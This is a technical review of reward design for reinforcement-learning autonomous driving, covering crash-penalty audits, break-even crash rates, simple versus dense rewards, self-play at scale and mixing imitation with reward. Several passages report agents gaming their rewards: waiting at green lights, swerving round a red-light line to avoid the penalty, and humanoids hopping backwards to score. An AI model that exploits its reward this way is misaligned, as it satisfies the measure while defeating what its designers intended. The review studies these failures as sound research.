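Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. Eight of the thirteen were among the ten papers studied in detail. Only two of those eight acknowledged using shaping, and none separated it from the reward for the desired outcomes or discussed whether it was safe.

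For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of these gave the car that crashes a higher return. The table shows four of those seven, along with a reward for crossing junctions that ranked the two cars correctly.

| Reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed trip |
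|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 2017 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, 2018 | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout driving, 2019 | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Driving with a separate motion planner, 2020 | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Junctions with a blocked view, 2018 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

A parked car can score below zero because some rewards penalize elapsed time or driving below a target speed. The exact returns depend on assumptions, such as a 1 km route where a paper gave no length, but most of the gaps between returns are too large for these assumptions to matter. Even if CARLA's damage term were 100,000 times larger, it would subtract only 2 from a return of about 500.

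All these rewards score a completed trip well above a crash, so a policy trained on them has no reason to seek collisions. But they penalise crashes too lightly, so a policy can score better by driving and crashing far too often than by not driving at all. They were also designed for research in simulators, and one of the seven was for a racing video game, where Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply.

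All eight groups that described their design process worked by trial and error. They chose some terms, trained a policy, watched it drive, and adjusted the terms or weights until it drove acceptably. Trial and error catches obvious loopholes, which may be why the audit found no spectacular ones. But it fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one length of training and the scenes the designer happened to try. It also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward suits the algorithm used to tune it.

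A designer makes sure that a reward works in the training scenes they have in mind, but the same reward may produce bad behaviour in a new kind of scene. To address this, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the policy treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and plan cautiously where that evidence leaves the designer's intent unclear.

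Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer can freely tune shaping that is separate from the true reward, since it only aids learning. A designer can also change the true reward if watching a policy has changed their view of what good driving is.

### How many crashes a penalty accepts

The check on risk tolerance asks how often a car could crash before the reward rated driving no better than staying parked. Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 1, half a trip earns 0.5, staying parked earns 0, and a crash costs c. A car that crashes halfway gets 0.5 − c. If p is the proportion of trips completed, driving and parking have the same average return when

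p × 1 + (1 − p)(0.5 − c) = 0,

which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = c − 0.5.

The left side is the number of completed trips per crash. Adding the half trip before the crash gives c trips, so the break-even distance is c × 10 km per crash. A penalty of 10 is ten times the value of a trip, but it gives a break-even distance of only 100 km per crash. Raising that distance to 800,000 km, which is close to the police-reported rate of one crash per 500,000 miles, requires a penalty of 80,000.

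Knox and colleagues ran this calculation on the two rewards that had ranked the crash below staying parked. The one for junctions broke even at one crash per 0.11 km, or about five successful crossings for each crash. The one for driving through crowds broke even at one crash per 1.02 km. For comparison, they estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States crash by multiplying the crash rate for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a policy to crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers.

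The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 to change the result. The break-even distance marks the worst driving that the reward still rates above not driving. This matters most when the policy is poor or when the only alternative to a risky move is to wait. The distance does not predict how often a trained car will crash, because a policy that can earn more reward by avoiding crashes will keep improving past that point.

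### When a large penalty stops the car

A crash penalty of 80,000 could teach the car not to move. A half-trained policy might crash every 50 km. Each crash would subtract 80,000 from its reward, and the driving in between would add only about 5, so staying parked would score much higher. Staying parked is the right choice for a policy that unsafe, but the policy then gets no more practice. Milder penalties can have a similar effect. *DriveMind* reports that one hand-written reward produced comfortable but often overly cautious driving because its large safety penalties outweighed the other terms.

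Knox and colleagues reply that training can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or that the penalty can start low and rise. In the example above, a policy that crashes every 50 km does better by driving than by parking if the penalty is below 5. Once it crashes only every 500 km, the penalty can rise to nearly 50. The low early penalty is a temporary form of shaping, and the final policy has to satisfy the true reward. Knox and colleagues did not test this schedule and listed a demonstration as future work.

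The schedule solves the problem of the car that won't move, but the last part of training is still hard. At one crash per 800,000 km, a batch of 1,000 ten-kilometre trips has about a 1 in 80 chance of containing a crash. Nearly every batch would return 1,000, and a batch with a crash would return about −79,000. A correct penalty therefore gives a very noisy signal, and the designer still needs dense feedback on near misses or a way to stage dangerous scenes.

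### Pricing outcomes and adding them up

The penalty of 80,000 came from a target crash rate, but a designer can also base a penalty on prices. Knox and colleagues suggest a reward that would measure, in money, how a drive changes expected profit, added up over everyone it affects. Researchers have used money as the reward for stock trading and tax collection, but Knox and colleagues knew of no driving policy trained this way.

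Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $10 to everyone concerned, after costs, and an average crash does $200,000 of harm. A crash then cancels the value of 20,000 trips, so driving breaks even at one crash per 200,000 km. That is four times the crash rate allowed by the target of one per 800,000 km. For prices to give the target rate, a crash would have to do $800,000 of harm. The results differ because pricing determines when a trip is worth its risk, while the target sets how safe a car ought to be. A regulator could reasonably insist on the stricter target.

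Pricing doesn't prevent double counting, and some prices, such as fuel's, keep changing. Knox and colleagues mention methods that train a set of policies for different weights, so a company could update the fuel price later without starting again.

A reward measured in money is still a sum of separate terms, so it gives a saved minute the same value whether the passenger arrives or the car crashes on the way. CARLA's reward adds 500 for the first half of a trip even when a collision ends the trip, which is why the crash scores so far above staying parked.

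A designer could reward progress only on drives without a collision, but that would make the reward sparse again. Potential-based shaping suits this case because it can reward progress during the drive and subtract that reward at the end. Alternatively, the designer could keep the objectives separate and rank them, as a rulebook does. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) takes this approach and notes that most driving rewards still combine all objectives into a single number.

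### Whether later rewards are better

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues covers papers up to 2023, including several from the earlier audit, so its sample is not independent of the audit's. The structure of the rewards had changed little. Thirteen of the papers added their terms together, and nine used weights that the designers could tune by hand. Nine left out comfort. None adapted its reward to the driving context, so the same terms applied on a quiet street and in heavy traffic. Some progress terms rewarded the car for driving away from its destination, because they measured speed or distance travelled instead of progress along the route.

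Abouelazm and colleagues did not calculate returns for a crash and a parked car, so we can't tell from their review how many later rewards would pass that test. They warn that a car stuck behind an obstacle may still score better by hitting it than by waiting, if the penalties for lost time add up to more than the collision penalty. The set of eight checks was the only method they found for validating a reward. They consider searching for loopholes by hand impractical in anything as complex as driving, and suggest using programs that generate dangerous scenes automatically.

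The risk problem is still present in a reward from 2026. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also trains a policy with just three terms: 2 for reaching a goal, and penalties of 0.5 for a collision and 0.5 for leaving the road. If a trip has one goal and each term applies once, driving scores higher on average than staying parked as long as fewer than 80 per cent of trips end in a crash. The longer reward has a collision penalty of 3, which lowers the limit to 40 per cent on the same assumptions, ignoring its small terms. Both rewards are for simulated driving, where crashes do no harm. The lane-centre term is also still used, in the longer reward, in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, and in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

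The biggest change is that AI models can now do the trial and error. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), an AI model writes the code for a driving reward, which is judged by how often the trained policy completes its task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods of this kind on robot tasks. In one round on a button-pressing task, a language model wrote eight rewards that all ran without errors, but the success rates of the policies trained on them ranged from 0 to 89 per cent.

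By Knox and colleagues' standard, such a search is acceptable if a separate measure of success stays fixed while the rewards change. The result then depends on that measure. In the robot study, two of the researchers watched videos of simulated humanoids that were supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand that scored about as well, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place.

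A robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to see in a video, so a person or model judging the robot only by video could easily miss the problem.

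## Training on reward at scale

Designers add hints such as a lane-centre term because they expect a policy to learn too slowly from outcomes alone, even though these hints can distort what it learns. Since 2025, several groups have trained policies on far more simulated driving than earlier researchers used, so researchers can now check how many hints driving needs.

### Paying only for progress

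One popular dense reward for CARLA comes from Roach, the expert that Zhang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. At each time step, hand-written rules set a desired speed, position and heading, and the policy gets more reward the closer it comes to them. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compares this to imitation learning, because the policy is in effect copying a rule-based driver. If the rules set a poor speed, the policy gets the most reward by driving at that speed.

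Some policies also learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward there, and traffic lights in CARLA stay red for much longer than they stay green. If a light is red for 40 seconds and green for 5, a car that never moves matches the desired speed for 40 of every 45 seconds and avoids having to cross the junction. Many policies stopped waiting at green lights with more training, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached one, presumably to catch the next red.

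CaRL's reward at time step t is

r(t) = RC(t) × Π p(t) − T.

RC(t) is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. The factors p, which lie between 0 and 1, reduce the points while the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. A collision or other major infraction ends the drive, so the car cannot earn the remaining points. T is a final deduction of 1 point for a collision or a red-light violation, and 0 otherwise.

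On a 2 km route, each metre is worth 0.05 points. If speeding multiplies the reward by, say, 0.5, a car that speeds for 100 metres earns 2.5 points for that stretch instead of 5, and it can't make up the difference elsewhere. The car earns nothing while waiting at a green light, and the reward doesn't specify how it should get past a van.

This reward is simple but not sparse, because the car earns points whenever it moves along the route. CaRL therefore tests whether a policy needs hints about *how* to make progress, not whether it can learn from arrivals and crashes alone.

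Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on both rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that alternates between collecting driving data and adjusting the policy. They varied the mini-batch size, the number of time steps PPO averages over for each adjustment. Large mini-batches let many simulators run efficiently in parallel. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of driving scores on Longest6 v2 across five training runs.

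| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The dense reward did better with small mini-batches, as earlier work would suggest. With large ones, it produced a policy that didn't drive at all on many routes. A stationary car can still earn the rewards for position and heading, and it lost only part of the reward for speed. By the end of training, the policy had started to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps removes some of the randomness that would otherwise move a policy out of such a local optimum.

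A simpler contributing cause may be that the policy was updated less often. Enlarging the mini-batch meant collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates, which left a quarter as many rounds for the same total amount of driving. A policy that was just starting to accelerate may have needed more time. The CaRL policy improved under the same conditions, so the difference between the rewards is real, but the dense-reward policy was not necessarily stuck permanently.

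Training CaRL on 300 million steps instead of 10 million, with a mini-batch of 16,384, then raised its score from 31 to 64. The training took a week on eight GPUs. All the planners below receive the exact state of the scene.

| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning, simple reward | 64 | 82% |
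| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning, dense reward | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning with a learned model of the world | 7 | 39% |

PDM-Lite has the unrealistic advantage of advance information about which staged hazard is coming. CaRL completed less of its routes than PlanT but committed fewer infractions. CaRL mainly failed by missing motorway exits and by being hit from behind, which CARLA counts against the car in front.

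CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach is weak evidence that CaRL's reward is better, because Roach trained on only 10 million steps and used its original training settings. With better settings and the same amount of experience, Roach's reward reached 34, close to the 38 that CaRL's reached with its larger mini-batch. The argument for the simple reward is that it kept working as training grew, but Jaeger and colleagues did not report a run of the dense reward on 300 million steps.

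CaRL's reward also fails the preference check from Knox and colleagues' audit. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. Suppose the van blocks the road at the halfway point, and the car must either make a risky pass or wait until time runs out. If q is the probability of a crash and we ignore discounting, passing has the higher expected return when

50(1 − q) − q > 0,

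which holds for any q below 98 per cent. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small on purpose, so that a beginner isn't discouraged from driving. In ordinary traffic, the car can usually wait a few seconds and pass safely, and a crash would cost it all the remaining points. The reward can therefore produce a careful driver when a careful option exists, but it would be a poor guide when the only safe option is to give up on the trip.

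### One policy driving every car

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used far more experience in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They built Gigaflow, a simulator at Apple in which one neural network controls up to 150 road users on a shared map, from lorries to pedestrians, so the traffic improves as the policy does. The policy trains by trying to reach goals on eight synthetic maps that the simulator stretches, skews and flips, without human recordings or scripted scenes.

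A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At an estimated cost of less than $5 per million km, the run costs under $8,000. Even at the human crash rate, that distance would include about 1,900 police-reported crashes, so training at this scale largely overcomes the shortage of crashes. The training program discards up to 80 per cent of the steps, mostly routine driving whose outcome was close to the policy's own value estimate.

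The reward that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call minimalistic has more terms than CaRL's. The car gains reward for reaching goals and loses it for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration or jerk. It also gains reward for staying near the lane centre and lining up with the lane, the sort of hints that CaRL leaves out.

The weights on these terms vary at random from one car to the next, so some cars drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the car it is controlling but not those of the cars around it, so it has to cope with any of these driving styles in them. After training, an engineer can choose a driving style by setting the weights.

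Gigaflow's success makes it unlikely that dense rewards in general fail at scale. Gigaflow used mini-batches of 256,000 steps, 250 times as many as in the training where Roach's reward failed. Roach's reward probably failed because its terms gave a stationary car too much reward.

Some skills appeared only after long training. In one test, several motorway lanes narrowed to one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars in the left lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, all the cars got through reliably. According to Jaeger and colleagues, earlier driving policies using PPO were trained for 1 million to 10 million steps. At that scale, a researcher would probably have concluded that Gigaflow's reward didn't work.

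Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three benchmarks without training on any of them. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, where the best earlier planner, the hand-written PDM-Closed, scores about 92.1. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. They attribute nine to sensor noise or invalid starting positions, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting, and two to other drivers running red lights. On Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, they judged 5 of 187 collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They had an interest in finding their own policy blameless, but they also published a video of every reported infraction.

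They also ran long simulations in which every car had safety-first weights. The policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. The comparison favours the policy, because the same cautious policy drove every other car in the simulation.

### A repeat that fell short

Other researchers have taken up the approach, including Charraut and colleagues with OpenGigaflow. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) had less success, but their paper, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, is especially useful because it reports in detail what went wrong. They trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run the policies on a real car.

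Their reward follows Gigaflow's, and they give the exact terms. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25. Hitting another vehicle subtracts C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. For the most cautious cars, with C at 1, a collision at 10 m/s subtracts 2 points. That equals the reward for eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving, since waypoints are about five seconds apart. Ignoring the smaller terms, a car that crashed like this once a minute would still outscore a parked one. As in CaRL, much of the loss from a crash is the reward the car would have earned afterwards.

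They trained two networks, a Transformer and a simpler design called Deep Sets. The CARLA rows give driving scores, and the Waymax row gives a composite that Gigaflow's developers devised.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Tartu, Transformer | Tartu, Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| LAV routes in CARLA | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| Longest6 in CARLA | 92 | 23 | 18 |
| Waymax | 99.16 | 96.35 | 93.61 |

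(The older Longest6 has much slower traffic than Longest6 v2, so Gigaflow's 92 isn't comparable with CaRL's 64.)

The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. They trained on 57 and 630 years of experience, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500, and never on CARLA's maps. A similar reward clearly doesn't guarantee similar driving, but given these differences, the Tartu results don't show that Gigaflow's were wrong.

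The worst failure was reward hacking. The Tartu simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and penalises a car for crossing the line on red. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA. About 84 per cent arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. In the other 16 per cent, the policy swerved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and entered the junction without a penalty. Gigaflow seems to have used a similar design but had very few violations, and Sisask and colleagues can't explain the difference.

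Their policy also got stuck in a version of the delivery van problem. It pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching, both cars braked in time, and then neither moved again. During training, the oncoming driver would have been a copy of the policy, with practice at resolving such deadlocks. CARLA's scripted drivers have no such practice, and Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relied too heavily on other drivers' cooperation.

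One remedy is to include less cooperative road users in training. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), from the driving software company Applied Intuition, used a reward like Gigaflow's but filled real street maps with scripted traffic, parked lorries, crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalkers. The policy scored 70.87 on InterPlan, a benchmark of unusual scenes that include passing a stopped vehicle and overtaking with oncoming traffic. The best earlier planner, which was hand-written, scored 63.66.

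On a larger set of InterPlan scenes, the policy was better at avoiding collisions than at getting past the obstacle, scoring 95.5 for avoiding collisions that were its fault but only 67.1 for progress along the route. Wu and colleagues credit the staged hazards for the overall result. This is plausible, but the planners they compare differ in many other ways.

### Scoring above the human recording

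The DriveZero system from Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car company, has two parts. DriveRL is a privileged teacher that learns from reward, and a camera planner then learns from the teacher's drives. The teacher's reward at each step is

r = h + (1 − d)(g + (1/H) Π q).

Here h is a penalty for a serious event such as a collision, d is 1 if that event ends the drive and 0 otherwise, and g is a single bonus for reaching the goal. The six scores q run from 0 to 1 and measure safety, rule compliance, and comfort. H is the maximum number of steps, 110, so perfect scores throughout a drive add up to 1.

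Multiplying the scores makes it harder for high scores to offset a low one. If five of them are 1 and the sixth is 0.2, the product is 0.2, while the average is 0.87. CaRL also multiplies its soft penalties.

The Xiaomi team reports a mean nuPlan score of 93.57 for the teacher when it uses a search while driving, and 93.01 without the search. The search samples alternative actions, simulates each one five steps ahead, and replaces the policy's first choice only if another action looks better by a set margin. The table compares the teacher, including the search, with a replay of the human driver's recorded path. In fixed traffic, the other cars also repeat their recorded movements.

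| Scenes | Human replay, fixed traffic | DriveRL, fixed traffic | Human replay, reactive traffic | DriveRL, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.53 | 95.54 | 80.32 | 94.53 |
| Test14-hard | 85.96 | 91.13 | 68.80 | 89.15 |
| Test14-random | 94.03 | 95.93 | 75.86 | 95.12 |

The large gaps in reactive traffic are misleading. A replayed driver can't respond when the simulated cars move differently from the real ones, so the replay may hit a car that the human would have avoided. Fixed traffic gives a fairer comparison, where DriveRL leads by 1.9 to 5.2 points.

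The results on nuPlan don't settle which kind of reward is best. On Val14 with reactive traffic, DriveRL scored 94.25 without the search, TerraZero 94.19, Gigaflow 93.8 and CaRL 90.6 (the figure in CaRL's own paper; the Xiaomi team's table gives 93.12). CaRL has the simplest reward and the lowest score, but it trained on 500 million steps, while Gigaflow trained on more than a trillion. Nobody has trained policies on all four rewards with the same network, simulator and amount of experience.

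The Xiaomi team ran a controlled comparison of training examples for the camera planner. On NAVSIM, the planner scored 93.92 when it learned from human trajectories and 93.61 when it learned from the teacher's trajectories in the same scenes. The human examples were slightly better, or at least no worse. The score rose to 94.41 when the teacher also drove towards other goals in each scene.

The team has also run DriveRL on a small fleet of real cars, including on a crowded city road. The evidence is a demonstration video, with no figures for distance driven or how often a safety driver had to take over.

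### Grading every trajectory

*ZTRS* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains a camera planner on rewards, without a teacher or any imitation loss. The planner chooses from a list of 16,384 trajectories. For each recorded scene, a program computes the EPDMS of every trajectory on the list. Training then raises the probability of trajectories that score above the scene's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

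This feedback is dense, with thousands of graded plans for each scene. But each grade covers a single four-second plan, and the planner never has to continue driving from where that plan would end.

Li and colleagues compared several training signals for the same planner on NAVSIM's ordinary test scenes.

| Training signal | EPDMS |
|---|---|
| Copy the human trajectory | 86.2 |
| Reward all trajectories, with a penalty for abrupt changes of plan | 85.3 |
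| Reward all trajectories, without that penalty | 84.2 |
| Copy the trajectory with the highest score | 76.7 |
| Reward one sampled trajectory at a time, with the penalty | 75.0 |

Copying the highest-scoring trajectory works badly because many trajectories score almost equally well. The top trajectory can pass on the left in one scene and on the right in a similar one, so the network has little pattern to learn. Rewarding all the good trajectories avoids this.

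Copying the human still gave the best result, even though the reward-trained planners learned from the same measure the test uses. On NAVSIM's harder scenes, ZTRS and the best imitation-based planner effectively tied, at 45.5 and 45.3. Li and colleagues also found only a small difference in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM, 28.9 against 28.6.

These systems show that a policy can drive well on current benchmarks without copying human trajectories. They are weaker evidence that training on reward works better than training on human trajectories. In the two direct comparisons, by the Xiaomi team and by Li and colleagues, training on human trajectories worked slightly better when both methods used the same scenes and goals. The advantage of reward seems to come from letting the policy practise in situations that the recordings lack.

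### The human judgement that remains

Human driving still influences some of these systems indirectly. ZTRS chooses from trajectories clustered from real drives in the nuPlan dataset, which already exclude most of the odd ways a car could move. DriveRL's training goals are places that the human driver reached later in the recording, so the policy has to find its own way there but doesn't have to decide which lane or side street is a sensible destination. Gigaflow and TerraZero depend less on human driving because they choose goals at random on a map.

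The camera planners also depend on pretrained vision. DriveZero's image network learned to reproduce the outputs of four existing vision models on a mixture of web and driving images. ZTRS starts from networks that other researchers had trained on perception tasks such as depth estimation. Neither planner learned to recognise objects from driving rewards alone. Both also include a component that learns to predict the scores given by the benchmark's human-written rules and helps choose the final trajectory.

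Engineers still have to choose the terms and limits of even a simple reward. Jaeger and colleagues had no human reference values for comfort in CARLA, so they set wide limits that the policy could meet, and they warn that the ride might be uncomfortable in a real car. When they moved CaRL to nuPlan, they added a small reward for every step that the car survives. Each nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and after finishing, the car receives no further reward for progress.

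Even when the weights are randomised, somebody has to set the range for each one and later pick the values for the finished car. Sisask and colleagues set nearly all of their weights to the maximum for testing. Wu and colleagues adjusted TerraZero's settings for each benchmark without retraining, which is useful but means that people chose the driving style to suit the test.

The tests reward different driving styles. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, whereas nuPlan's score ignores red lights and strongly rewards progress. A policy can do well on both, as theirs did, even if no one has decided how heavily running a red light should be penalised.

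### Conventions and courtesy

Self-play trains cars to avoid one another, but many conventions would achieve this. For example, traffic could flow safely if cars on side roads always went first, although this would break the law almost everywhere. Self-play therefore gives the policy no particular incentive to learn the convention that people use.

Sisask and colleagues tested this with 63 scenes in which one car approached from a main road and another from a side road with a stop line, which means "give way" in their simulator. The cars would have collided if neither had slowed down. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the scenes. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one scene, which suggests that it had learned to negotiate junctions safely without learning who has priority.

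The policy usually did not stop for pedestrians. The reward included nothing for letting people cross, and the policy could not directly observe which objects were pedestrians. In 64 scenes with someone waiting at a crossing, it stopped in 39 per cent. When the person was already walking, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind them in 71 per cent and drove in front of them in 15 per cent. Passing behind a pedestrian avoids a collision but may frighten the person.

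The policy did follow some driving conventions. In 127 of the 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for a turn, it changed lanes in time, although before left turns it often waited until the last three seconds. Wu and colleagues report that a policy trained only on American streets drove just as realistically in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. However, the map records the legal direction of each lane and the reward favours following it, so the policy kept left by following the mapped lanes, as it had learned to do in training.

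Wu and colleagues also used a Waymo benchmark that scores how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, from 0 to 1. TerraZero scored 0.632 and Gigaflow 0.619, while recorded human driving scored 0.722. On a later version of the benchmark, TerraZero scored 0.740 and a model trained on human recordings scored 0.766. TerraZero's closest simulated path to each recorded one was off by 6.07 m on average, compared with 1.47 m for that model. Self-play produced traffic that resembled human traffic overall, but its vehicles often made different choices from the recorded drivers.

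An engineer can add a missing convention to the reward if a program can recognise it. For example, TerraZero's simulator requires a car to stay below a set speed for a certain time at a stop sign. Giving way is harder to define, because a car that arrives early and drives on may have judged the gap well or forced the other driver to slow down. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car gave way at a stop line, and suggest learning such behaviour from human driving.

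## Combining imitation with reward

The Tartu policy learned through self-play to avoid collisions at junctions, but it did not learn who had priority. Recordings of human drivers contain that convention, but they are little help once a policy reaches a situation the drivers never met. Many developers therefore combine imitation with a reward. They use imitation to teach ordinary driving and road etiquette, because examples are plentiful and rewards for such behaviour are hard to write. The reward provides feedback in situations missing from the recordings.

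### One objective with two terms

Waymo researchers tried this on a large scale in 2022 with BC-SAC, which adds behaviour cloning to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC). In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, they look for the policy π that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ R(s, a)] + λ E[log π(a | s)].

The first term is the expected return when the policy itself drives in simulation. The second covers only the recordings, and rises as the policy gives more probability to the action a that the human took in situation s. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts. (SAC also adds a bonus for keeping actions varied.)

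Behind the delivery van, a scene similar to many in the recordings, both terms apply. Waiting four seconds may earn the same reward as waiting ten, so the imitation term determines which the policy learns. But if the policy has pulled out too early and is facing an oncoming car, there are probably no similar recordings, so the useful signal comes from the reward. Nobody has to program this switch. However, the same network handles both situations, so training on the recordings also affects what it does in situations they don't cover.

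The reward can be simple because the policy learns much of its behaviour by imitation. BC-SAC's reward has two penalties, one for coming within a metre of another vehicle and one for coming within a metre of the road edge or leaving the road. A gap of 0.4 m to the van reduces the reward by 0.6 per step. No term covers progress, comfort or traffic law. A stationary car gets the highest possible reward, zero, as long as it is at least a metre from other vehicles and the road edge, so the policy has to learn to move from the imitation term.

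A simplified example shows the effect of λ. Suppose 80 per cent of drivers pass the van with half a metre to spare, 20 per cent leave a full metre, and the close pass costs 0.5 points. If p is the probability that the policy passes close, training maximises

−0.5p + λ(0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p)).

With λ at 5, the best p is 78 per cent, almost the same as the drivers'. It drops to 55 per cent with λ at 0.5 and 8 per cent with λ at 0.05, but it never reaches zero, because ln p falls without limit as p approaches zero. The policy therefore keeps some probability on everything that drivers did, including their mistakes.

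### Results in the hardest scenes

The Waymo researchers used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model estimated how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in each segment, and the researchers grouped the test scenes by that estimate. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which each policy, trained on the hardest tenth of the data, hit something or left the road. MGAIL is a form of imitation learning that trains the policy in simulation to end up in the same situations as the human driver.

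| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | All scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reward only (SAC) | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 88% |

In the hardest group of scenes, BC-SAC failed 38 per cent less often than MGAIL and 40 per cent less often than the policy trained on reward alone. The group has about 1,200 scenes, so BC-SAC had roughly 31 failures and MGAIL had 51. Over all scenes, MGAIL did slightly better, although the difference is within the variation between training runs. The reward therefore helped where the researchers expected it to, in dangerous scenes with few examples.

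Training on just the hardest 1 per cent of segments raised behaviour cloning's failure rate over all scenes from 3.64 to 6.85 per cent, but BC-SAC's only from 2.81 to 3.38 per cent.

Some of BC-SAC's safety may come from driving shorter distances, since it covered 88 per cent of the distance the human drove. A small progress reward recovered much of the lost distance without many more failures, but a large one made the driving worse.

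The other road users in the study's simulation replayed their recorded movements, so it can't show how a real driver would respond to an unusual move. The researchers sorted 40 failures of each method by cause. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, a replayed road user ran into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. Another 7 of BC-SAC's failures, but none of MGAIL's, involved moving into the wrong lane or merging badly. This suggests that the BC-SAC policy had not learned all of the human drivers' good habits. The reward had no term for lanes, so it didn't correct these errors.

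Training also gave the policy little incentive to plan far ahead. The discount factor was 0.92, so if the simulation ran at 15 steps a second like the recordings, a penalty four seconds away counted for less than 1 per cent of its full value. Passing the van takes about four seconds. The failure rate counts only the two kinds of event that the reward penalises, so it can't show whether the car was courteous or got stuck.

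### Practising in reconstructed scenes

BC-SAC received the positions of other vehicles directly. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy that uses cameras, in a simulator built from real drives. The simulator uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs fitted to recorded images. It can then render what the cameras would capture from positions the car never occupied.

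The network first learned to recognise roads and other road users, then to copy 2,000 hours of expert driving. In the third and last stage, it trained in 3,968 reconstructed scenes of risky, dense traffic, alternating between reinforcement learning steps and imitation steps on real recordings. The reward penalises hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed one, straying too far from the human driver's path and pointing too far from that path's direction. Any of these also ends the drive, because the rendered images become unreliable afterwards.

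Gao and colleagues varied the ratio of reinforcement learning steps to imitation steps in the last stage and tested each policy in 337 other scenes.

| Reinforcement : imitation | Collision rate | Mean distance from the human's path | Forward jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 22.9% | 0.238 m | 3.93 |
| 2 : 1 | 13.7% | 0.274 m | 4.54 |
| 4 : 1 | 8.9% | 0.257 m | 4.50 |
| 8 : 1 | 12.5% | 0.323 m | 5.29 |
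| 1 : 0 | 14.3% | 0.345 m | 4.20 |

The 4:1 mixture had the fewest collisions, so imitation helped prevent collisions as well as making the driving look human. But 4:1 and 8:1 differ by only about 12 scenes, and there is only one result for each ratio, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

The reward reduced collisions only when combined with auxiliary objectives that gave denser guidance. If the car hits something ahead, one such objective lowers the probability of every faster action and raises that of every slower one, instead of adjusting only the action the policy took. Similar objectives train the policy to steer away from fixed obstacles and back towards the human's path. Without the auxiliary objectives, the collision rate was 24.9 per cent, no better than with imitation alone. It was 18.7 per cent with them but without the standard reinforcement learning objective, and 8.9 per cent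 with both.

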